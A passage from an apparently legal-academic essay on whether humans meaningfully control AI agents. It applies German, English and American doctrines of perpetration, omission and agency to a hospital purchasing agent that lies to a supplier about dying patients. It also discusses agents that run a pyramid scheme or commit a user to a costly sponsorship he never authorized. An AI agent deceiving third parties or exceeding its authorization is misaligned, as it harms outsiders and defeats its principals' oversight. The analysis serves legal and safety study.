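Legal scholars disagree about whether to call such behaviour intentional. Krook holds that an artificial entity cannot have a guilty mind because it has no mind. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, a research project on harmful agents, treats AI agents as a category of actors between persons and things. In its view, they may commit crimes intentionally but, like young children, cannot be guilty. The researchers say that AI crime occurs only when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it with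 the required state of mind. This definition depends on the agent's conduct and leaves aside its responsibility. Navarro-Dolmestch likewise leaves aside the responsibility of what he calls actants.

Teichmann would object that software decides nothing and that treating it as an actor distracts from the people behind it. The objection is convincing when there is such a person. If the hospital manager tells the agent to deceive the courier about a particular box, she has chosen the victim and the lie, and the agent transmits her decision as a letter would. The word "another" in section 25 of the German code would then cause no difficulty, because she would be acting through the courier, a human being, by means of the agent.

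The objection is weaker if she did not order the deception. Saying that the agent steered the courier does not excuse her, but it identifies which decisions no human made. Denying that an AI can steer people would not change that, and it might lead the hospital to conclude that the courier had control merely because he was the last person to touch the box.

An AI agent can therefore control an act in the factual sense without being a perpetrator. Greco's description of control as a synthesis of reality and valuation allows for this, since only the factual part carries over to an AI. Some may prefer to reserve "control" for people and say that an AI "steers". The courier lacks control whichever word is used for the AI.

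### Innocent agency in English law

English lawyers treat the case of the nurse and the syringe as one of innocent agency. A person who gets someone else to perform a criminal act can be guilty as the perpetrator if the other person is innocent. Krook explains that the other person may be innocent because they are under ten, have a defence of insanity, or lack the state of mind that the offence requires. He quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who compared the innocent agent to a puppet.

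Innocent agency resembles indirect perpetration, but it depends more on the innocence of the person who carries out the act and less on the control of the person behind it. In the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly gave part of it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murdering the child, although he had not chosen that victim or the moment. Under a strict test of control, a court would at least have to ask whether he could have stopped his wife.

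The English concept is also narrower than its German counterpart. German courts accept a perpetrator behind a guilty executor, as in the Cat King and East German border guard cases. In England, the person behind a guilty executor would normally be an accessory instead. Even the eleven-year-old whom the uncle sent to kill his mother would have been old enough to be guilty in England, so his age alone could not have made him an innocent agent.

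Mistakes can protect an innocent agent too. In *Cogan and Leak* (1976), a husband who knew his wife did not consent to sex with his friend led the friend to believe she did. A jury convicted the friend of rape, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because of that belief, while upholding the husband's. The judges thought the prosecution could have charged the husband as the perpetrator, acting through an innocent man. Krook is wrong that the friend was never charged.

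When an AI agent deceives a courier, English law can easily explain why the courier is innocent. But the doctrine of innocent agency attributes the innocent person's act to a guilty one, and here there may be only software behind the courier. If the user did not intend the crime either, the courier has no guilty principal. German law has the same problem for a different reason, since it recognizes an instrument only if there is an indirect perpetrator.

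### Krook's scenarios

Krook uses three main scenarios to argue that AI agents create a responsibility gap, where no one answers for a crime. He relies mainly on English law.

In the first, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people to register a company and organize meetings, and the scheme is running within weeks. The user intended no crime and is shocked. The agent exceeds a lawful instruction, although under the doctrine the scheme may not count as an excess because the instruction was so open.

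In another scenario, an anonymous user hides behind a shell company or runs a freely available model without an account. Investigators cannot find the user or the instructions, so they cannot tell whether the agent followed them. The hired worker may be the only person they can identify, and Krook suspects this would give them a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. The agent's messages to the worker may also be the best remaining evidence of what the user wanted.

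Finally, a user starts a team of agents, which recruit further agents and hire people. The work is split among separate cells, as in a terrorist organization, so nobody in one cell knows what the others are doing. The agents may come from several companies, which makes it harder to blame any one developer.

Krook considers the agent itself beyond criminal liability in all three. His conclusions about the humans are as follows:

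| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| Anonymous user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Team of agents hires people | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

He adds both a user who deliberately has an agent commit a crime and a group of users with differing intentions, which makes twenty combinations of scenario and party. He finds the deliberate user clearly liable. In ten other combinations, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the remaining nine he finds none.

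These figures make the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine combinations without liability concern the AI agent, which appears once in every scenario. Also, not everyone who contributes to a crime has to be liable for it. If a court convicts the bank robber, the clerk's going free does not create a gap. Similarly, a courier who knew nothing is rightly not guilty, and this leaves a gap only if nobody else is liable.

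The anonymous user presents a problem of evidence. Someone who deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime is guilty even if the police never find them, just as an unidentified burglar is guilty of burglary. Better records of who runs which agent could help identify such users, but a new rule on perpetration would not.

Krook is also too generous to some users and too strict with others. In German law, a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", thinks it possible that this will lead to fraud, and accepts that possibility may have the intent that fraud requires. A court would still have to decide whether the user committed the fraud. English courts may treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it. Krook also suggests that a user who orders one crime is liable for a more serious crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. He relies on a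 1985 decision whose rule the UK Supreme Court abandoned in *Jogee* in 2016. Foreseeing the crime is now only evidence that the user intended to assist or encourage it.

Krook is still right that there is a gap in responsibility when an AI agent commits the wrong itself, the user neither intended nor accepted it, and the people the agent hired knew nothing. Employers have always given staff vague goals, but if a salesman told to make lots of money commits fraud, he is guilty, even though his employer usually is not. If an AI agent takes his place, his responsibility disappears and nobody else automatically becomes responsible instead.

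Most proposals to fill the gap would place liability on a human who should have done better. The Max Planck Institute project proposes punishing only the humans behind an agent, if they failed to build in a mechanism that makes it comply with the law or delegated to it carelessly. Krook proposes liability without proof of fault for users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge, an offence of deliberately bypassing an AI model's safeguards, and stricter liability for developers. Such rules might make people more careful, but the courier would have no more control over the delivery than before, even if a court fined him for it.

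### A human at every step

The gap in control can therefore remain after lawmakers close the gap in liability. It can also be hard to see, because when an agent works through people, every document has a human name on it.

Suppose the hospital puts several people between its purchasing agent and the medicine. The manager sets the goal. A finance clerk approves the payment after the agent reports that the supplier had stock to spare. The supplier's employee releases the boxes because she believes patients are about to die. The courier delivers them, and a pharmacist checks the label and signs for them. On paper, every step after the agent's message involves a human.

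Yet the agent chose the supplier, the time and the story, and none of these people knows that the story is false. The last four have formal blocking power over the purchase. The clerk can withhold the money, the employee can keep the stock, the courier can refuse the job and the pharmacist can send the boxes back. But they have no reason to use that power because they don't know they are being deceived.

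The number of humans involved in an act therefore does not measure human control, and neither does their position in the sequence. A definition of meaningful human control has to require that at least one of them knows the decisive fact while they can still stop or change the act. That person also needs a way to learn the fact that does not depend on the agent, since an agent that deceives the courier may also deceive his supervisor.

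In the hospital example, the pharmacist knows that no patient is about to die, and the supplier's employee knows that the agent has said one is. If the employee telephones the pharmacy before releasing the stock, she will learn that the message is false and can refuse to release it. She would then have more control over the release than anyone at the hospital who had approved the purchase.

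## Objections to the criminal-law test, and rival tests

Under the criminal-law test, a human controls an AI agent's act only if they settled the act's important features in advance, or know what the agent is about to do while they can still change it. Lawyers designed the underlying doctrine for a different purpose, and there are serious reasons to doubt that it is suited to defining meaningful human control of AI agents.

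### Does responsibility explain control?

One objection is that the doctrine is circular. A person commits an offence through someone else (the executor) only if they control the act. Under the responsibility principle, they never control it if the executor is fully responsible. A court decides whether the executor is responsible by considering the executor's age, mental state and any threat against them, without first asking who controlled the act. The finding on responsibility therefore determines the finding on control, and "control" is only a name for the result.

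If this is right, the doctrine cannot help to define meaningful human control. People want that definition partly because control is supposed to explain why a human is responsible for what a machine does, so explaining control by responsibility would be circular.

In his doctoral thesis, *Die mittelbare Täterschaft als Zurechnungsbegrenzung*, Gründel (2026) rethinks the relation between the two. He begins with victims who contribute to their own injury. If someone sets a bear trap and the victim steps into it, lawyers can call the victim an instrument against himself. But suppose someone shoots a man whose breathing moves his chest, so that the bullet enters a few millimetres to one side. The victim's movement also affects this wound, but it would be absurd to call the gunman an indirect perpetrator.

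Gründel concludes that courts do not need to attribute the victim's or the executor's conduct to the person behind it, because that person's own conduct has already caused the result. The court only has to ask whether the victim's or executor's conduct breaks the link between the two. On this view, indirect perpetration limits a liability that would be far too wide if it depended on causation alone.

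Control still has a place in this scheme, and it comes before responsibility. Gründel treats control as a fact and uses it to decide whether the person behind is responsible as a perpetrator. Legal rules can then correct the result by holding someone responsible who had no control, or by relieving someone who had it. Since either can exist without the other, control and responsibility are different concepts.

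Court practice partly supports this reply. Eisele reports that in the case of the uncle and the eleven-year-old, the boy's age did not by itself give the uncle control. The Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht's checklist for students, *Übersicht Mittelbare Täterschaft*, also lists two separate conditions, that the person who carries out the act is not punishable and that the other person dominates by knowledge and will. The second condition would be unnecessary if the first always produced it.

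The reply does not rescue the strict responsibility principle, and some circularity remains in cases of coercion. A threat excuses the bank clerk only if it concerns life, limb or freedom. If the robber threatens to reveal an affair instead, she may feel just as unable to refuse, but she remains responsible, so under the principle he does not control the theft. Whether he controls it therefore depends on a rule about excuses. This hardly affects control over an AI agent, which has nothing to lose, but it would matter if an agent threatened a human courier.

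Gründel does not discuss AI, but his distinctions fit the hospital case well. The manager's instruction caused the lie to the supplier, since the agent would not have written to anyone without it. If a human clerk had freely decided to lie, that decision might have broken the causal link to her instruction. An agent cannot break the link in that way, because it is not responsible for anything. The manager is still not the perpetrator, because she caused the lie without controlling it. A court could decide separately whether she must answer for it.

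### How vague is the test?

The criminal-law doctrine may only replace one vague phrase with another. Existing definitions of meaningful human control are of little use in hard cases because they rely on words such as "sufficient". The doctrine's own terms, "central figure" and "holding the events in one's hands", are also too vague to settle hard cases, and judges in such cases weigh all the circumstances.

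The doctrine's history gives this objection some support. Gründel traces the idea to Lobe, who wrote in a commentary on the criminal code that the perpetrator's will must actually dominate and direct the execution of the act. Welzel held that the perpetrator shaped the act through a planned, steering will. Gallas, another of Roxin's predecessors, required the perpetrator to follow a programme that puts the result in his hands. A man who stabs his neighbour is the perpetrator under all three formulas, but they give little guidance on whether the uncle controlled the boy.

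*Die Architektur der Beteiligungsformen* (2013) offers an explanation for why the boundary is so blurred. Lawyers now accept almost any prompting as instigation, even the creation of a tempting situation. They want a more serious label for people whose influence continues into the execution of the crime, so they stretch the concept of perpetration to include them. The same could happen with AI agents. If typing one sentence counts as directing an agent, a company will want a stronger term for people who really supervise one.

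A BGH decision published in 2025, about another doctor who had assisted a suicide, shows both the vagueness and a way to reduce it. Gründel points out that the judges announced a test that weighed several factors but then relied mainly on facts about control: the doctor had a special position because of his profession, had overwhelming power to prevent the suicide, and lowered the other person's inhibitions. Gründel complains that they named no further criteria. The criminal lawyer Christian Jäger suspects that they wanted to remain free to acquit helpers in later cases. A court can use an open formula because it decides each case as it comes, but the hospital needs an answer before its agent writes to anyone.

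The best reply is that people can check the facts that the label is based on, as the hospital can by asking the four questions about target, time, intensity and termination. Those questions don't settle which features of an act are important. A feature could count as important if changing it might have made a harmful act harmless or a forbidden act permissible. The greeting in the agent's email would then be unimportant, but the claim about dying patients would be important.

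Borderline cases remain. If the agent writes that the hospital's stock "could run out any day" when it will last another ten days, people may disagree about whether the exaggeration matters. But a disagreement about one sentence in an email is easier to settle than one about what "meaningful" control means.

### Harm that nobody intended

The doctrine distinguishes perpetrators from instigators and helpers only in intentional offences, because under German law instigating or helping requires someone else's intentional act. In negligence offences, anyone who carelessly causes the harm is a perpetrator, and Heinrich (2024) accordingly teaches that there is no indirect perpetration. If an engineer carelessly releases a faulty agent and a manager carelessly leaves it unsupervised, a court can convict both without deciding which of them controlled the agent.

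Much of the harm from AI is unintended. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, a chapter on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, Bo considers unintended harm the most likely and most difficult kind of case. The objector can therefore conclude that the doctrine does not help where people most need a definition.

The objection is correct about liability. But a person can control an act without intending harm, and one can ask who controlled an act even when a court would not need to. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was allegedly streaming television on a phone. As Bo recounts, American accident investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver but dropped the investigation of the company.

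If the allegation is true, the driver had the power to brake but did not know that she had a reason to. She did not control whether the car hit the pedestrian, and probably nobody did. The negligence charge did not require a finding that she had control, because it was based on her lacking control that she should have had. Knowing before the crash that nobody was in control of the car would have been useful for preventing it.

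The focus on intention raises the subtler problem of whether people must know that they are in control. In a case that Gründel discusses, a man goes to a pharmacy to collect his chronically ill friend's usual medicines and asks for "the necessary" remedies. The pharmacist, who knows that the two have quarrelled, wrongly thinks the man wants poison. He approves and hands over a poison that looks just like the medicine. The man gives it to his friend, who dies.

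The pharmacist is not guilty of helping in a killing, because the man did not intend to kill. Nor is the pharmacist an indirect perpetrator, because he did not know that the man was mistaken. He can at most be guilty of negligence, although he wanted the friend dead. He alone knew what was in the packet and could have saved the friend with a telephone call, but he did not realize that the call would tell the man anything new.

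A supervisor can make the same mistake with an AI agent. Suppose the manager knows that a supplier's stock is an emergency reserve. She approves an email to that supplier because she assumes that the agent has this information too and will request only ordinary stock. She has the decisive knowledge, but it does not help her steer the agent. A test of control should therefore require supervisors to know which important facts the agent lacks, though this goes beyond what Gründel proposes.

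### Punishing and preventing

A criminal court may convict only if it is convinced of the accused's guilt, since it is worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer a demanding test for who counts as a perpetrator. People who want to prevent harm have to act on much smaller risks, so a threshold that protects defendants may be the wrong one for safety.

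Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. Suppose checking a message costs the hospital 5 euros in staff time, a harmful lie costs a supplier 10,000 euros, and a check always finds the lie. Checking is worth its cost once more than one message in 2,000 contains such a lie:

5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005

If reviewers find only 60% of the lies, checking is worthwhile once the probability of a lie reaches about one in 1,200, which is far too low for a criminal conviction.

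Yet a demanding test of control suits prevention better than the objection suggests. Such a test makes it harder to convict the manager, but also harder for the hospital to claim that a human controls its agent. If a court doubts that the accused controlled the act, it has to assume that they did not. Similarly, a cautious hospital that doubted whether a human controlled its agent would assume that no one did, and keep the agent waiting for approval.

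Küpper recounts that lawyers first used indirect perpetration to fill gaps in criminal liability, so they did not develop the doctrine only to protect defendants. A court that wants to close such a gap may find control too easily. The Brazilian presumption about company directors is an example.

The objection still holds in one respect, because control is only one of the things that matter for prevention. The doctrine can help show whether the manager controls a message, but not whether her control is worth 5 euros. To judge its worth, somebody has to estimate how likely and how serious the harm is. Legislators can also punish dangerous conduct before it causes harm, and Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, considers a general offence of this kind for AI products.

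### Control over risks

García Alfaraz considers making risk the object of control. She suggests that if nobody determines what an autonomous weapon finally does, the law could address how people create, limit and supervise the risks of using it. The relevant conduct would be breaching duties in designing, training, authorizing or deploying the system. In one version, anyone who creates, activates or maintains an autonomous system without minimum safeguards, and so produces an impermissible risk, would count as an indirect perpetrator.

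Much then depends on what people could foresee. In one of her examples, a commander sends a drone into a densely populated area knowing that it has a 30% error rate and mistakes people with farm tools for armed fighters. The drone kills dozens of civilians, and she treats his acceptance of the risk as a form of intent. In another, a commander is negligent because he activates gun turrets at a border without checking their settings. The turrets treat any metal object as a weapon and kill refugees carrying pots and cutlery.

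In another example, a solar storm disturbs the sensors of a thoroughly tested surveillance drone, which fires at civilians. García Alfaraz considers this an accident for which nobody is criminally liable. Nobody is liable under control over the act either, but the two approaches describe the event differently. Those in charge of the drone had arguably controlled its risks as well as anyone could, but no human controlled the shot.

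The same difference appears in the hospital example. If the hospital has tested its agent, limited its budget and blocked false medical claims as well as it can, it has controlled the risk of a lie, but no human controls a lie that the agent still tells and nobody notices. If the manager starts the agent without any safeguards, García Alfaraz's proposal could make her an indirect perpetrator because she controlled so little. This may be a sensible rule about blame, but calling it control is confusing.

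García Alfaraz herself worries that a focus on risk may lead legislators to create offences that presume danger, or to punish people for a result without proof of intent or negligence. She rejects such liability without fault as incompatible with criminal law, partly because the accused may not have controlled the consequences. So even in her account, control over risks does not make control over the act unnecessary.

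### What programmers could foresee

Bo argues that programmers' control over autonomous weapons begins when they write the program and continues while others use it. Debates about these weapons usually focus on users because programmers seem too remote from the battlefield, but she replies that programmers make crucial decisions about how a system perceives its surroundings, moves and reacts to change.

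Bo starts from the ordinary test of causation, under which conduct causes a result if the result would not have happened without it. This is too broad for AI, because data suppliers, users and the system itself all contribute. She therefore also requires that the programmer was able to understand and foresee the risk, and that preventing it was part of the programmer's job. If someone else labels the training data wrongly, for instance, the programmer arguably could not foresee the resulting error and so did not control it. Bo connects the foresight requirement with the tracing condition.

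Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the purchasing agent invents facts when a deadline is near, and that preventing this is their job. Under Bo's test, they can have control over the lie even though they have never heard of the supplier and cannot see the message. Under the narrower test of control over the act, they may control how strongly the agent tends to invent facts, but they do not decide whether it lies to this supplier on Wednesday, unless the tendency is so strong that they can predict the lie.

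Bo's test is useful for assigning work inside the vendor. It focuses on the people who can correct a fault in every copy of the agent, which no hospital manager can do. But it makes control depend on job descriptions. If the vendor has one team train the agent and another test it, but makes no team responsible for preventing false statements, each engineer can say the risk was outside their job. The law would then need to decide which jobs a vendor must create.

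### Duties to supervise

For some offences, Roxin himself relied on duty instead of control. In what he called duty offences, the perpetrator is the person who breaches a special duty that arises outside criminal law, regardless of who carries out the act. Suppose the trustee of a pension fund gets an accountant to move the fund's money to a friend. The trustee is the perpetrator because he had a duty to protect the fund, even if the accountant knew everything and chose the time and method.

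This category fits only part of the hospital example. The manager has a special duty towards the hospital, so the category could apply if she let the agent waste the hospital's money. But the lie harmed the supplier, and she has no comparable duty to look after the supplier's interests.

Liability for omission applies more widely. García Alfaraz gives three conditions for it. The person must have had a legal duty to prevent the harm, and that duty may come from a statute, a contract, a role they have taken on or their power over a source of danger. They must have had a real chance to prevent the harm, and it must have happened because they did not act. She doubts that liability for omission helps much with fully autonomous weapons, since a commander may have the duty but no way to stop the attack.

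An organization that runs an AI agent is closer to the parent of a young child than to a commander. Young children act on their own, and the law does not hold them responsible, but their parents have to supervise them. Lawyers still discuss how far this duty goes. Annika Bünzel's case note in HRRS (June 2026) addresses when parents answer for their minor children as a source of danger. The organization might have a similar duty, because it has brought the source of danger into the world and can decide what the agent has access to.

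Suppose the agent's draft to the supplier contains a lie and sits in a folder for an hour before it goes out, and the manager knows she is supposed to check the folder. If she does not look, she lacks control over the lie under the doctrine, because she does not know about it. But she had a duty and a real chance to prevent it, which may be enough for liability by omission if she also had the required intent or was negligent. If the message goes out at once, she has no such chance, and any omission must be her earlier failure to set up a check.

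The two approaches agree once she learns the truth. If she discovers the lie on Thursday and could still cancel the courier, she controls whether the delivery goes ahead, and letting it continue may breach her duty. The approaches also complement each other. Assigning a duty specifies who ought to have control, which definitions of meaningful human control often don't, but it does not ensure that the person has the power or knowledge to fulfil it.

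### Setting the means or only the result

American law on employers and contractors comes closest to addressing the case of a user who gives an agent a goal and leaves the rest to it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies this law to AI agents. If the person who hires a worker controls how the work is done, the worker is an employee, and the employer is liable for wrongs the employee commits in the course of the job. If the person hiring specifies only the result, the worker is an independent contractor, and the person hiring is generally not liable for the contractor's methods.

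Yao compares a user who gives an AI agent a bare goal with someone who hires a contractor. One of his examples, taken from a newspaper report, is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. Heyneman could not afford that and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

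In Yao's view, Heyneman had authorized the attempt to get into Davos but not the sponsorship, so liability should fall mainly on the companies that built or deployed the agent, if they let it make such commitments without spending limits or asking for confirmation. A user who knowingly gives an agent unlimited authority to pay may share the fault.

To sort such cases, Yao would have courts examine the agent's log for four things:

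- whether a human set an overall goal;
- whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful one;
- whether the harmful step was within the permissions the agent had;
- whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible or affecting third parties.

The hospital manager set the goal, and the agent lied as a step towards getting the medicine. Presumably it also had permission to email suppliers. It affected an outsider without asking the manager, so the vendor or the hospital should probably have required confirmation. Under both Yao's test and control over the act, the manager did not control the lie. Both tests also support requiring confirmation, which can give her the knowledge and the power to stop the message.

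They give different results when the agent disobeys. If the manager writes the text herself and the agent replaces it with a false story, the criminal-law test treats the lie as an excess, which she does not control. An employer, by contrast, may be liable when an employee lies to get the job done, even against instructions. The employer escapes liability only if the employee departs substantially from the job for the employee's own purposes, which American lawyers call a frolic. Yao applies similar reasoning to an AI system that abandons its user's goal, and would hold the developer liable.

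The agency test can also count unused power as control. American courts may treat someone as an employer because they have the right to control how the work is done, even if they seldom use it. A manager who is allowed to rewrite every message but never opens one could therefore pass this test, although she knows nothing about the lie.

Another difficulty is that users can reduce their liability by giving less detailed instructions. A manager who writes careful instructions looks more like an employer than one who types a single sentence and leaves the agent to work alone. Yao limits this effect by making deployers liable for missing safeguards. He also cites a California law under which people who develop, modify or use an AI system cannot defend themselves merely by pointing to its autonomy. Still, a hospital that wants its managers to steer its agents should not adopt a rule that rewards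 them for giving less direction.

### Three versions of the hospital example

The approaches differ most clearly when the hospital's precautions change. In one version, the manager gives the agent only a goal, with no safeguards. In another, the hospital and the vendor have tested the agent thoroughly, but it tells a kind of lie nobody could have foreseen. In a third, the manager must approve each message and does so without reading it. The table shows whether the person or organization named in each row has the control the approach requires or, for omission, a real chance to prevent the lie.

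| Approach | Bare goal, no safeguards | Tested agent, unforeseeable lie | Approval without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the act (manager) | No | No | No |
| Control over risks (hospital) | No | Yes | No, unless other safeguards work |
| Bo's test (vendor's programmers) | Yes, if they could foresee the lie and had to prevent it | No | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Omission (manager) | Only by adding a safeguard earlier | No | Yes |
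| Agency law (manager) | No | No | Probably, because she has the right to change each message |

Control over the act gives the same answer in every version, so it cannot distinguish a careful hospital from a careless one. A hospital writing rules for its staff, or a court deciding whom to blame, also needs one of the other approaches. But the other approaches can give a positive answer even when no human knew about the lie. The hospital with the well-tested agent could truthfully report that it had controlled its risks, but not that a human had controlled what the agent told the supplier.
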